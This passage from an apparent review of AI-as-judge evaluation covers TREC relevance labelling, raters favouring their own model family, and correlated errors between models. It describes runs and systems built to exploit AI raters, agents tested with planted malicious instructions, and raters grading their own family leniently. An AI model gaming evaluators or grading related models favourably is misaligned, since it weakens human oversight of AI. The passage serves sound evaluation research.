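The claim is about average scores for whole systems, and a rater can rank systems well while getting many individual labels wrong. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on five earlier TREC collections, UMBRELA's kappa with human assessors was only 0.42 to 0.50, while the tau for one common metric was 0.85 to 0.95. Errors on individual passages partly cancel out over many queries, provided they don't favour particular systems.

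Whether AI labels reproduce the human ranking also depends on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports earlier work in which they reproduced it on three metrics but not on precision and recall in the top ten results.

### The reply from Clarke and Dietz

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, December 2024) disputed the conclusion using the same competition. Clarke and Dietz had both worked on the 2023 paper that warned against abandoning human labels.

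They argued that a tau of 0.89 is high partly because the competition included weak systems, which any reasonable rater can tell from strong ones. Researchers usually need to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the top 20 systems by human labels, tau was 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. The system ranked first by UMBRELA's labels came fifth by human labels, and the system ranked first by human labels came sixth by UMBRELA's.

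This is a fair objection to using the labels for close comparisons, but 0.51 is hard to interpret on its own. People had labelled only 27 of the 301 queries, and the study gave no error bars, as Clarke and Dietz point out. Strong systems have similar scores, so a few labels can change their order. Two groups of human assessors might also disagree about many of those pairs, and Clarke and Dietz give no figure for that.

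Their other evidence is a run that Clarke's team entered to exploit AI labels. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. It then set the final order using AI comparisons between the highest-graded passages. The run, called uwc1, placed 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. Another published prompt was close enough that the team didn't need UMBRELA's exact one.

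We can't tell from a single run how often this would happen by accident. Using an AI rater inside a search system isn't cheating. Another run from the same team used a language model to reorder the organisers' baseline results, which rose from 9th place to 4th by human labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. The technique made the search better, so developers have good reason to adopt it even if they don't want to influence the evaluation.

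### When every system uses the labelling model

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone adopted it. They reordered the passages in each submitted run according to UMBRELA's labels, and the runs scored higher when evaluated with human labels. But scoring the reordered runs with UMBRELA's labels made the evaluation circular, because it tested each ranking against the same labels used to create it.

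The table gives tau between the automatic and human rankings.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Clarke and Dietz give 0.63 as the overall figure, although it leaves out the 15 weakest of the 75 systems. Among the top five, tau was −0.40.

The negative figure is striking but sensitive to small changes. Five systems make only ten pairs, so −0.40 means seven were in the opposite order, and reversing one would move tau by 0.2. The table also suggests that circularity did not cause most of the disagreement near the top, because tau among the top 20 was already low for the runs as submitted and reordering reduced it by only 0.07.

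The change in the scores themselves is stronger evidence. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels, which would mean nearly perfect search results. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. A developer who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that almost nothing was left to improve.

The simulation is a worst case because it used the same labels for reordering and scoring. A real system would run the model again, perhaps with a different prompt, and get somewhat different labels. Those labels would share many but not all of the rater's errors, like the related model's labels in the 1,000-case example.

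### Later tests of circularity

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) provides direct evidence, from two older TREC collections, that AI raters are significantly biased towards search systems that use language models to order their results. The raters were also more lenient than people and had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences between systems.

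Meng and colleagues tested for circularity in eight re-rankers, models that put search results in order, from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1). Each re-ranker also served as a rater, and its labels were used to score nine systems: a standard keyword search, and that search with its results reordered by each of the eight models. Each rater's labels tended to give the highest scores to its own ranking and to those of its family. For example, labels from the smaller RankLLaMA model placed its own ranking first and the larger model's second, and labels from the larger model reversed that order.

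The preference for a model's own ranking is almost inevitable in this design. A re-ranker sorts passages by relevance score, and the researchers labelled a passage relevant if its score was high enough. The passages labelled relevant are therefore already at the top of the model's own ranking, which makes it Soboroff's perfect ranking.

The preference for relatives is more informative, because those models compute their own scores. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA raters also each scored the other's family second-best. They scored Rank1, which writes out its reasoning first, much lower, and in some cases little better than keyword search.

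Rank1 also scored low against human labels, which avoid circularity, but those scores may have been unfair. On the 2021 collection, assessors had never labelled about 24% of the passages in the top ten results of the smallest Rank1 model, compared with 3% for the smaller RankLLaMA model. TREC normally treats unlabelled passages as irrelevant, so a new kind of system can lose points for finding passages that older systems missed.

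Leniency is a separate problem. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label passages from the 2019 and 2020 collections as relevant or not. Taking the human labels as correct, the AI labels were too generous for 19% to 45% of passages and too strict for 2% to 11%, depending on the model and collection. The models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so evaluators couldn't find the errors by checking only the uncertain labels.

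The inflation could change the ranking of systems if it raises some systems' scores more than others'. Yu and colleagues found that the labels depended on features other than relevance. When they shortened passages without changing the meaning, the models gave them lower grades, so a system that returns longer passages could gain an undeserved advantage. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and stronger raters may be less sensitive to such features.

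Systems can also exploit an AI rater without sharing its training. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) took a system that writes answers from retrieved documents and adapted it to suit an AI rater. The system could reach near-perfect scores if its builders knew or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the rater's prompt or the facts an answer should contain. The paper recommends keeping those details secret and using more than one evaluation method.

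### TREC's move to several models

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who helped develop UMBRELA, co-wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) with Clarke, Dietz and others. The paper sets out conditions for using AI labels. It recommends checking individual labels against human ones as well as comparing rankings, and avoiding any rater that may also be part of the tested system. If several models vote on a label, evaluators should leave out the vote of any model related to the system they are scoring.

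*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a later reply from the UMBRELA side. The organisers replaced GPT-4o with five models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen3 model and two sizes of GPT-OSS. TREC's record of their combined labels, *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025), describes a majority vote. The overview calls the automatic method a reliable substitute for human evaluation when comparing whole runs, but says it deviates on single queries.

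The published scores support this up to a point. People labelled 22 of the 105 queries, and on the main metric the same ten runs scored highest under the human and automatic labels, with the same runs in first and second place. But 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten runs were in a different order, which gives a tau of 0.51. Many of these reversals mean little, because the runs that people placed fourth to ninth were within 0.013 of each other.

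Agreement on single labels was much weaker. The competition also invited teams to submit their own automatic relevance labels, on a scale from 0 to 4. The best of 36 submissions reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human labels. Upadhyay and colleagues describe this agreement as limited.

The overview doesn't test whether runs gained from using the same models as the raters. One of the organisers' runs offers a small check, since its re-ranker and one of the five raters were both from the Qwen3 family. The run came seventh by both human and automatic labels, so it had no visible advantage, though the automatic labels also depended on four other models. The question will matter more if search systems adopt the same method as the evaluation, and some already use something similar. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) lists "ensemble judging" as a component of its entry.

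## Do AI raters favour answers from their own family?

When an AI rater supplies the case labels, a related model can gain points because the two make the same mistakes. A rater that grades answers could add a second distortion by favouring its own answers (self-preference) or those of other models in its family (family preference). Both are hard to measure because they include only favour that the quality of the answers doesn't explain.

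### Why a raw gap proves nothing

Suppose a rater scores its own answers 0.90 out of 1 on average and other models' answers 0.80. The gap could be favouritism, or the rater's own answers could be better. Human scores for the same answers help to distinguish the two explanations.

| | Rater's average | People's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own answers | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
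| Other models' answers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

People also prefer this model's answers, by 0.07, which accounts for most of the rater's gap of 0.10. The rater scores its own answers 0.08 higher than people do, but it also scores other answers 0.05 higher. Subtracting this general leniency leaves a preference of 0.03 for its own answers.

Even the 0.03 could arise without favouritism, because the subtraction assumes that the rater and the people spread their scores equally widely. If the rater's scores rose by 1.43 points for each point on the human scale, a quality difference of 0.07 would produce the whole gap of 0.10.

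### Adjusting for quality with a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle all of these problems in one equation. Leaving out some minor terms, it is:

rater's score = rater's leniency + slope × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

The slope is how much the rater's score rises when the human score rises by one point. The own-answer bonus applies only if the rater wrote the answer, and the family bonus only if another model in its family did. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the own-answer bonus is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the rater's answer and another model's answer, the rater gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

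The Amazon Web Services researchers collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models in the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then rated the same answers.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. GPT and Claude raters also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral raters did not. The effects were small, but they could change a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. A 0.02 difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, would be about as large as the self-preference the study measured.

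The adjustment depends on the human scores, which were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28 across the six qualities, although all three people agreed 81% of the time, which is possible because most scores were high. Random error in the human scores flattens the slope, so the regression corrects too little for real differences in quality. Suppose a rater's scores truly rise by 0.8 per point of quality, but noise lowers the estimated slope to 0.4. If a model's answers are 0.05 points better, this rater will score them 0.04 higher without any favouritism. The regression attributes only 0.02 of that to quality and counts the other 0.02 as favour.

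This error would make strong models appear to favour their own answers and weak models appear to mark theirs down, which matches only some of the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured its own answers even though it was not a strong model, and Llama 3 8B was harshest on faithfulness to the source text, where people saw little difference between the models. The results also stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from AI raters in other families. This is a useful check, although AI raters may share tastes that people don't have.

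### Keeping the answers and changing the rater

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares how different raters judge the same answers, so it doesn't need a human score for every answer. If Qwen answers do better with a Qwen rater than with other raters, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference, because all the raters judged the same answers.

The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one rater from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 raters). No rater judged its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

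Each comparison is worth one point. The winning answer gets the whole point, and the two answers get half each if the rater calls a tie or picks a different winner when their order changes. A family's support is its average share of the point.

| Family | Support from its own rater | Average support from the other raters | Lift | Naive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
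| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The lift is the difference between the two support columns, apart from rounding. Qwen answers got support of 0.620 from the Qwen rater and 0.544 from the other raters, a lift of 0.076.

The naive gap is instead a rater's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families. Each rater's support for the four families must add up to 2. The Qwen rater gave its own family 0.620, so it gave the other three an average of (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460. Its gap of 0.160 makes the rater look heavily biased. The Yi rater gave its own family 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, so it looks unbiased.

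These gaps combine raters' favour for their own family with the strength of that family's answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest, and even raters from other families preferred them more often than not. Strength contributes 0.084 to Qwen's naive gap and favour contributes 0.076. Yi's answers were the weakest, so strength contributes −0.080 to its gap and nearly cancels the 0.076 from favour. Across the four families, the naive gap correlated at 0.95 with answer strength.

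The average lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The naive gaps have the same average because the strengths cancel out across families. The naive method therefore gives the right average here but the wrong lifts for individual raters.

The lift compares a rater with the other three, which also have favourites, so it can overstate the rater's bias toward its own family. Suppose every rater adds five points to its own family's chance of winning any comparison. The Qwen rater then raises Qwen's support by five points. The Yi rater lowers it by five points in comparisons with Yi and doesn't change it in the other two pairings, so it lowers Qwen's support by 1.7 points on average. The Gemma and Llama raters have the same average effect. The lift is 5 + 1.7 = 6.7 points, although each rater's bonus is only five.

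Awuni and colleagues note that a 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking. The lift and the gaps measure different things, but the comparison suggests that favouritism of this size could matter when models' scores are close.

### How firm the result is

The direction of the effect is well supported. All four lifts are statistically significant, and the average lift was positive in all 72 alternative analyses, which varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the raters. The size of the effect is less certain, because the average lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across those analyses. Leaving out the Qwen rater reduced the average lift to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other rater increased it.

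Position bias is one reason for the uncertainty. The raters changed their pick in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma rater did so in 78.8%. Scoring these pairs as half a point each stops position bias from looking like family preference, but it also hides any real family preference in them. Among pairs where the rater picked the same answer both times, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure isn't an estimate corrected for position bias, because selecting only these pairs also changes the mix of prompts and raters.

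Even when all raters score the same answers, a Qwen rater's extra support for Qwen answers may be deserved. It might rate a correct Qwen answer highly when other raters wrongly mark it down, for example because Qwen models are more accurate on the subject.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether differences in answer quality explained the family effect by asking three researchers to judge 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. They dropped one annotator under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. Adding their shared verdicts to a regression barely changed the family effect on the matched pairs, from 0.370 to 0.382. This is mildly reassuring, but controlling for noisy labels can't remove much of a real quality difference. The AI raters matched the human consensus on only 57.1% of those 266 pairs, compared with 42.1% for always choosing the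 most common label.

The study also used old models, from four families that all date from 2024, and included no closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The prompts were in English and open-ended, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or code, where raters can check answers more objectively.

### Do raters prefer text they find predictable?

One explanation for family preference is familiarity. A language model uses probabilities to choose its words, and the same probabilities can measure how predictable another model's text is to it. Models in a family learn from similar material, so their answers tend to be predictable to each other. If a rater gives higher marks to predictable text, it will favour answers from its own family even without recognising their source.

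Awuni and colleagues measured predictability over the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) was −0.69 when the rater and the answer came from the same family and −1.38 when they did not. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

They then added predictability to a regression that already adjusted for the strength, length and style of the answers. The coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This means that sharing a family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 12%, down from about 35%.

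This result doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because a common cause could produce the same pattern. For example, a developer might train all its models to open with a direct answer and then list the steps. A rater from that family would find such an answer predictable, and might also have learned to consider that format good. The format would then explain both the predictability and the high mark.

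Predictability may also reflect real quality, if clear and correct answers are easier to predict than muddled ones. Adding a variable to this type of regression can also change the scale of the other coefficients, so the percentage drop doesn't measure a share of the effect. A better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same, as Awuni and colleagues suggest.

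A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* offers another explanation. A rater without a reference answer more or less has to solve the question itself. Two copies of a model are likely to reach the same answer, so each will tend to mark the other correct. The commenter notes that the same would happen with a person who graded their own work.

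Having an unrelated model reword an answer should weaken a rater's preference for its own family if familiar wording is the cause, but should make little difference if the cause is agreement about content. Both explanations could also be true. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other AI models as its standard of quality, found that a rater's response style and the data from its later training both influence self-preference.

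### A small effect in a safety test

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect when AI raters judged AI agents. They planted malicious instructions in material an agent would read during its work, such as a file. The rater then read a record of the agent's actions and decided whether the instructions had influenced them. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated the same 2,996 records.

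GPT-4o-mini flagged records from GPT agents at a rate 1.0 percentage point below the average of the other two raters, and records from all other agents at a rate 1.5 points above it. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 2.4 points, so GPT-4o-mini was slightly more lenient towards its own family.

The calculation corrects for GPT-4o-mini's general strictness, since it was stricter than the other raters on most agents. Without this correction, the difference on GPT agents would have been only 1.0 point. However, the other two raters may have favourites of their own, and Nguyen and colleagues give no margin of error for the 2.4 points. They describe the effect as about a tenth as large as the differences between the tested models. It would therefore rarely change a comparison between a very safe agent and a very unsafe one, but it could matter for two similar agents.

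### Large differences that may be leniency

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, report much larger differences. Five models filled in a missing medical term in each of 3,800 German exam questions. Nine AI raters, including those five models, then used reference answers to mark the responses correct or incorrect.

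Four of the five models passed their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than raters from other families did. Qwen3-4B passed its own answers 4.4 points less often. In five of the six comparisons where a model rated a different model from its own family, it passed the answers 4.0 to 11.5 points more often than outside raters did. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points less often. The confidence intervals for all eleven differences exclude zero.

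As in Awuni's study, the raters judged identical answers, so differences in quality can't explain the results, but differences in leniency can. If a rater's pass rate is ten percentage points higher than its peers', whoever wrote the answers, it will appear to favour its own answers by ten points. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this problem because a rater can't raise one answer's score without lowering the other's, whereas a rater that marks answers one at a time can pass them all.

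Philipp and colleagues could have subtracted each rater's leniency towards unrelated models, since every rater graded all five models' answers. They also had ten physicians' labels for the answers, but didn't use them to calculate favour. The study is good evidence that the choice of rater changes a model's score, but weaker evidence that family is the reason.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) shows how large differences in leniency can be. Human annotators had labelled 711 chatbot answers as only partly in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and AI raters had to call each one aligned or misaligned. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini called 62.3% of them misaligned, while the Qatari model Fanar called 90.8% aligned. Researchers who don't adjust for leniency could easily mistake a difference this large for favouritism.

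### Studies that found little or no favour

Raad and colleagues also compared the raters' accuracy on answers from different families. They used an F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms into one measure of agreement with the human labels. With detailed instructions, the GPT, Grok and Gemini raters each had a lower F1 score on answers from their own family than their average across the other three families, but the differences were all under 0.01.

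This suggests that the raters had no special skill at judging answers from their own family, but it doesn't test whether they favoured those answers. A rater that wrongly passes five of its family's answers and wrongly fails five others from the same family is inaccurate but not biased. To test for favour, an evaluator would need to compare wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. When each developer's own model was also the rater, an Anthropic model complied in 81.6% of cases, an OpenAI model in 75.9% and a Google model in 64%. The scores were not very different when the researchers averaged the verdicts of one rater from each company.

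That is some evidence against strong favouritism, but the comparison would understate any favouritism because the developer's own rater supplies a third of the average. If that rater scored its family six points higher than each of the other two did, its score would be only four points above the average. Raters may also differ in general leniency, which could hide favouritism in a strict rater or look like favouritism in a lenient one.

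Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared raters trained to have different characters. These raters scored the same stories quite differently, but they favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a family with a story's author didn't help a rater recognise the author's character.

### Does a more capable rater show less bias?

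*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better models show less self-preference, as they should if it were simply poor judgement. The study covered 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the researchers paired answers of equal quality, so that any consistent preference for the rater's own answer would count as bias. They did this without human labels, so the results depend on how well their method matched the answers.

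Capability was uncorrelated with low bias, or in some cases negatively correlated with it. This suggests that evaluators can't count on removing the bias by switching to a more capable rater. Tech Times goes further and concludes that more capable models often had a stronger bias, which a lack of correlation doesn't show. Having raters score several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

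The Claude results from Spiliopoulou and colleagues are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the three Claude models, was the only one with clear self-preference. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and noise in the human scores would produce the same pattern.

### Why the results vary so much

Some of the variation in reported bias comes from whether studies measure scores or count wins. Suppose two answers deserve scores of 0.95 and 0.94, and the rater adds 0.02 to the weaker one because a model from its own family wrote it. The average score hardly changes, but the weaker answer now wins. A bias of a few hundredths in scores can therefore change win rates by several percentage points, especially if many of the answers are close in quality.

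The task probably matters too. A rater can give more weight to style when choosing the better of two essays than when deciding whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries for most models. They point out that the summaries came from older datasets, which the raters might have seen in training, so the type of task may not be the cause.

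In the example of the neighbour's dog, a rater has little room to favour its own family if one answer gives a dose and another refuses. It has more room if an answer gives no dose but mentions which drugs make dogs drowsy. Family preference is likely to matter most for such borderline answers, and their share differs between benchmarks.

The strength of the preference also differs between families. Llama had the smallest lift in the study by Awuni and colleagues, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama raters. This may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different versions of Llama and different methods, or it may be that some developers' training gives their models a more distinctive style.

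Models from different companies can also be related. Tech Times describes a problem called preference leakage, in which a developer trains a model on text from another model, and a rater related to that other model then favours the trained model's answers. A study that treats such a rater as an outsider will underestimate the favouritism, because its comparison group favours the same answers. Choosing a rater from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers often don't disclose what they trained on, so an evaluator can't be sure that the rater is unrelated.

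## Why models from different developers make the same mistakes

An evaluator can avoid most family preference by choosing a rater from another developer, but the rater and the tested model may still be wrong about the same cases. Models have correlated errors when they are wrong about the same cases more often than would be expected by chance, given their error rates. Measuring this takes some care, because accurate models agree on most cases anyway, and many models get the same hard questions wrong.

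### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which also tested models as answer keys, first measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. With four options per question, two models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would match a third of the time.

The study applied this measure to two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face.

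| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

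The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. The increases come from a regression that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than the developer, so two strong models from different companies would typically share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

In a third data set, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. The errors of more accurate models were again more alike, while sharing a developer made no clear difference.

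Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. No public statement links the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain without a common origin.

The 33% random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models choosing independently would give the same wrong answer on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the questions they both miss. Much of the 60% agreement on HELM could therefore come from tempting options. The study notes this problem and adds that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers closer to the right one.

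The measure also doesn't work when the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", because two raters who are both wrong about a case always give it the same label. For such labels, an evaluator has to measure how often the raters are wrong about the same cases.

### Why accuracy must be taken out first

As two models become more accurate, they are both right or both wrong on a larger share of cases, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

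| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 50% |
| Both right or both wrong, expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Both right or both wrong, observed | 88% | 75% |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The two models in pair A are each right 90% of the time, so they would be expected to agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of items. Error consistency corrects for chance in the same way as kappa, which gives pair A a score of (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The models in pair B agree less often than those in pair A, but more of their agreement is beyond what accuracy explains.

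Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version, called CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
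2. Work out the agreement expected from two independent models. Each gives the correct option its average probability and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones.
3. Put the observed and expected agreement into the kappa formula.

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.7 on average. Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

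One drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA can rise just because models become more confident. For example, two identical models that give each of four options a probability of 0.25 get a CAPA of 0, because their observed and expected agreement are both 0.25.

### Similarity rises with capability

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. The trend also appeared when they counted only each model's top answer, so the more accurate models' greater confidence can't fully explain it.

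One study tested whether similarity affects grading by having nine models grade free-text answers from a range of other models, without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the tested model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A rater from another developer could therefore still favour a tested model if the two make similar mistakes. However, the result is a correlation, and the researchers note that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

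### Hard questions

Part of the overlap may exist because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is 70% accurate overall, so the chance formula predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. Even if their errors are independent within each half, the actual figure is 70.5%, which gives an error consistency of 0.30.

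Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom co-wrote the original study of shared wrong answers, reanalysed the two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they adjusted for difficulty, the excess correlation became much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs of models.

The second experiment shows why this result may not overturn the earlier findings. The correlation nearly vanished when the analysis included only OpenAI's models, even though these models probably share training data and methods. It reappeared when other companies' models were added. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models miss a question because of the same flaw in their training, the method treats the question as hard and the results don't show the shared flaw.

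Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right for HELM. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to their origins than to their accuracy or their strengths by subject. The researchers concluded that difficulty doesn't explain all of the shared error there.

Goel and colleagues had found that similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. They were examining the trend with capability, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that difficulty explains much of the overall level of similarity.

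The remedy for shared mistakes depends on their cause. If three raters mislabel a case because their training had the same gap, a rater with different training may get it right. If the case is hard, another developer's model will probably get it wrong too, and the evaluator needs a better-informed rater.

### Shared training data and methods

Developers train their models on overlapping web text, so an error common on the web could reach all the models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about writing systems from models in four families. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they misjudged the same features in the same direction. Shared web text would produce this pattern, but since all four families learned from the web, the study can't show whether a model trained on other material would avoid the errors.

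*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also suggests training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The way the study calculated errors inflates these figures. It subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast probability, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the events happened, even two forecasters who picked probabilities at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

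The evidence about training methods is more direct. Goel and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, rose from 0.04 for the base versions to 0.17 for the tuned ones. Between Falcon3 and a Mistral model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. One possible reason is that developers tune their models on similar examples. However, these are only a few models, and some of the rise could come from greater confidence after tuning.

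The comparison also included a Falcon model built on a different design, Mamba. Before tuning, it was more similar to the ordinary Falcon model than to Llama or Mistral, which suggests that shared training mattered more than design. After tuning, the ordinary Falcon model was closer to Llama and Mistral than to the Mamba version, so design may matter too.

Models that share a habit can also appear to share a gap in knowledge. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that the largest pattern in their errors, after overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options. The pattern depended mainly on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it probably explains little about today's best raters.

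### Wrong gold labels

Two accurate models can also appear to share errors because the gold labels are wrong. If a benchmark mistakenly labels the request about drugging the neighbour's dog "safe", every rater that correctly answers "unsafe" is marked wrong on the same item.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 gold labels are wrong, there are two possible labels, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that are each 95% accurate will both be right on about 27 of the 30 mislabelled cases, which will be scored as shared errors. They will both be wrong on only two or three of the other 970. About nine in ten of their apparent shared errors are therefore correct answers, compared with about one in seven for two models that are each 70% accurate.

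Flawed labels could therefore make errors look more correlated as models improve, the trend both leaderboard studies found. Goel and colleagues examined tuning, difficulty and design as possible causes, but not flawed labels.

Incorrect labels can't explain all shared error, because models also share errors where labels are nearly perfect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) included a set of carefully constructed statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Errors on these statements had an average correlation of 0.28 between models.

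### Two models judging the same claims

A November 2026 study mainly tested whether two models would share fewer errors if researchers examined the models' internals instead of relying on their answers. In it, 15 open models from five families, with up to 405 billion parameters, judged whether claims were true.

The researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

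false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same false claim 8.8% of the time. Independent errors would produce 4%, and the correlation adds 4.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces the total to 7.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to about 6.1%.

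Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, after adjusting the answers so that both methods labeled the same number of claims as true.

| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
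| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

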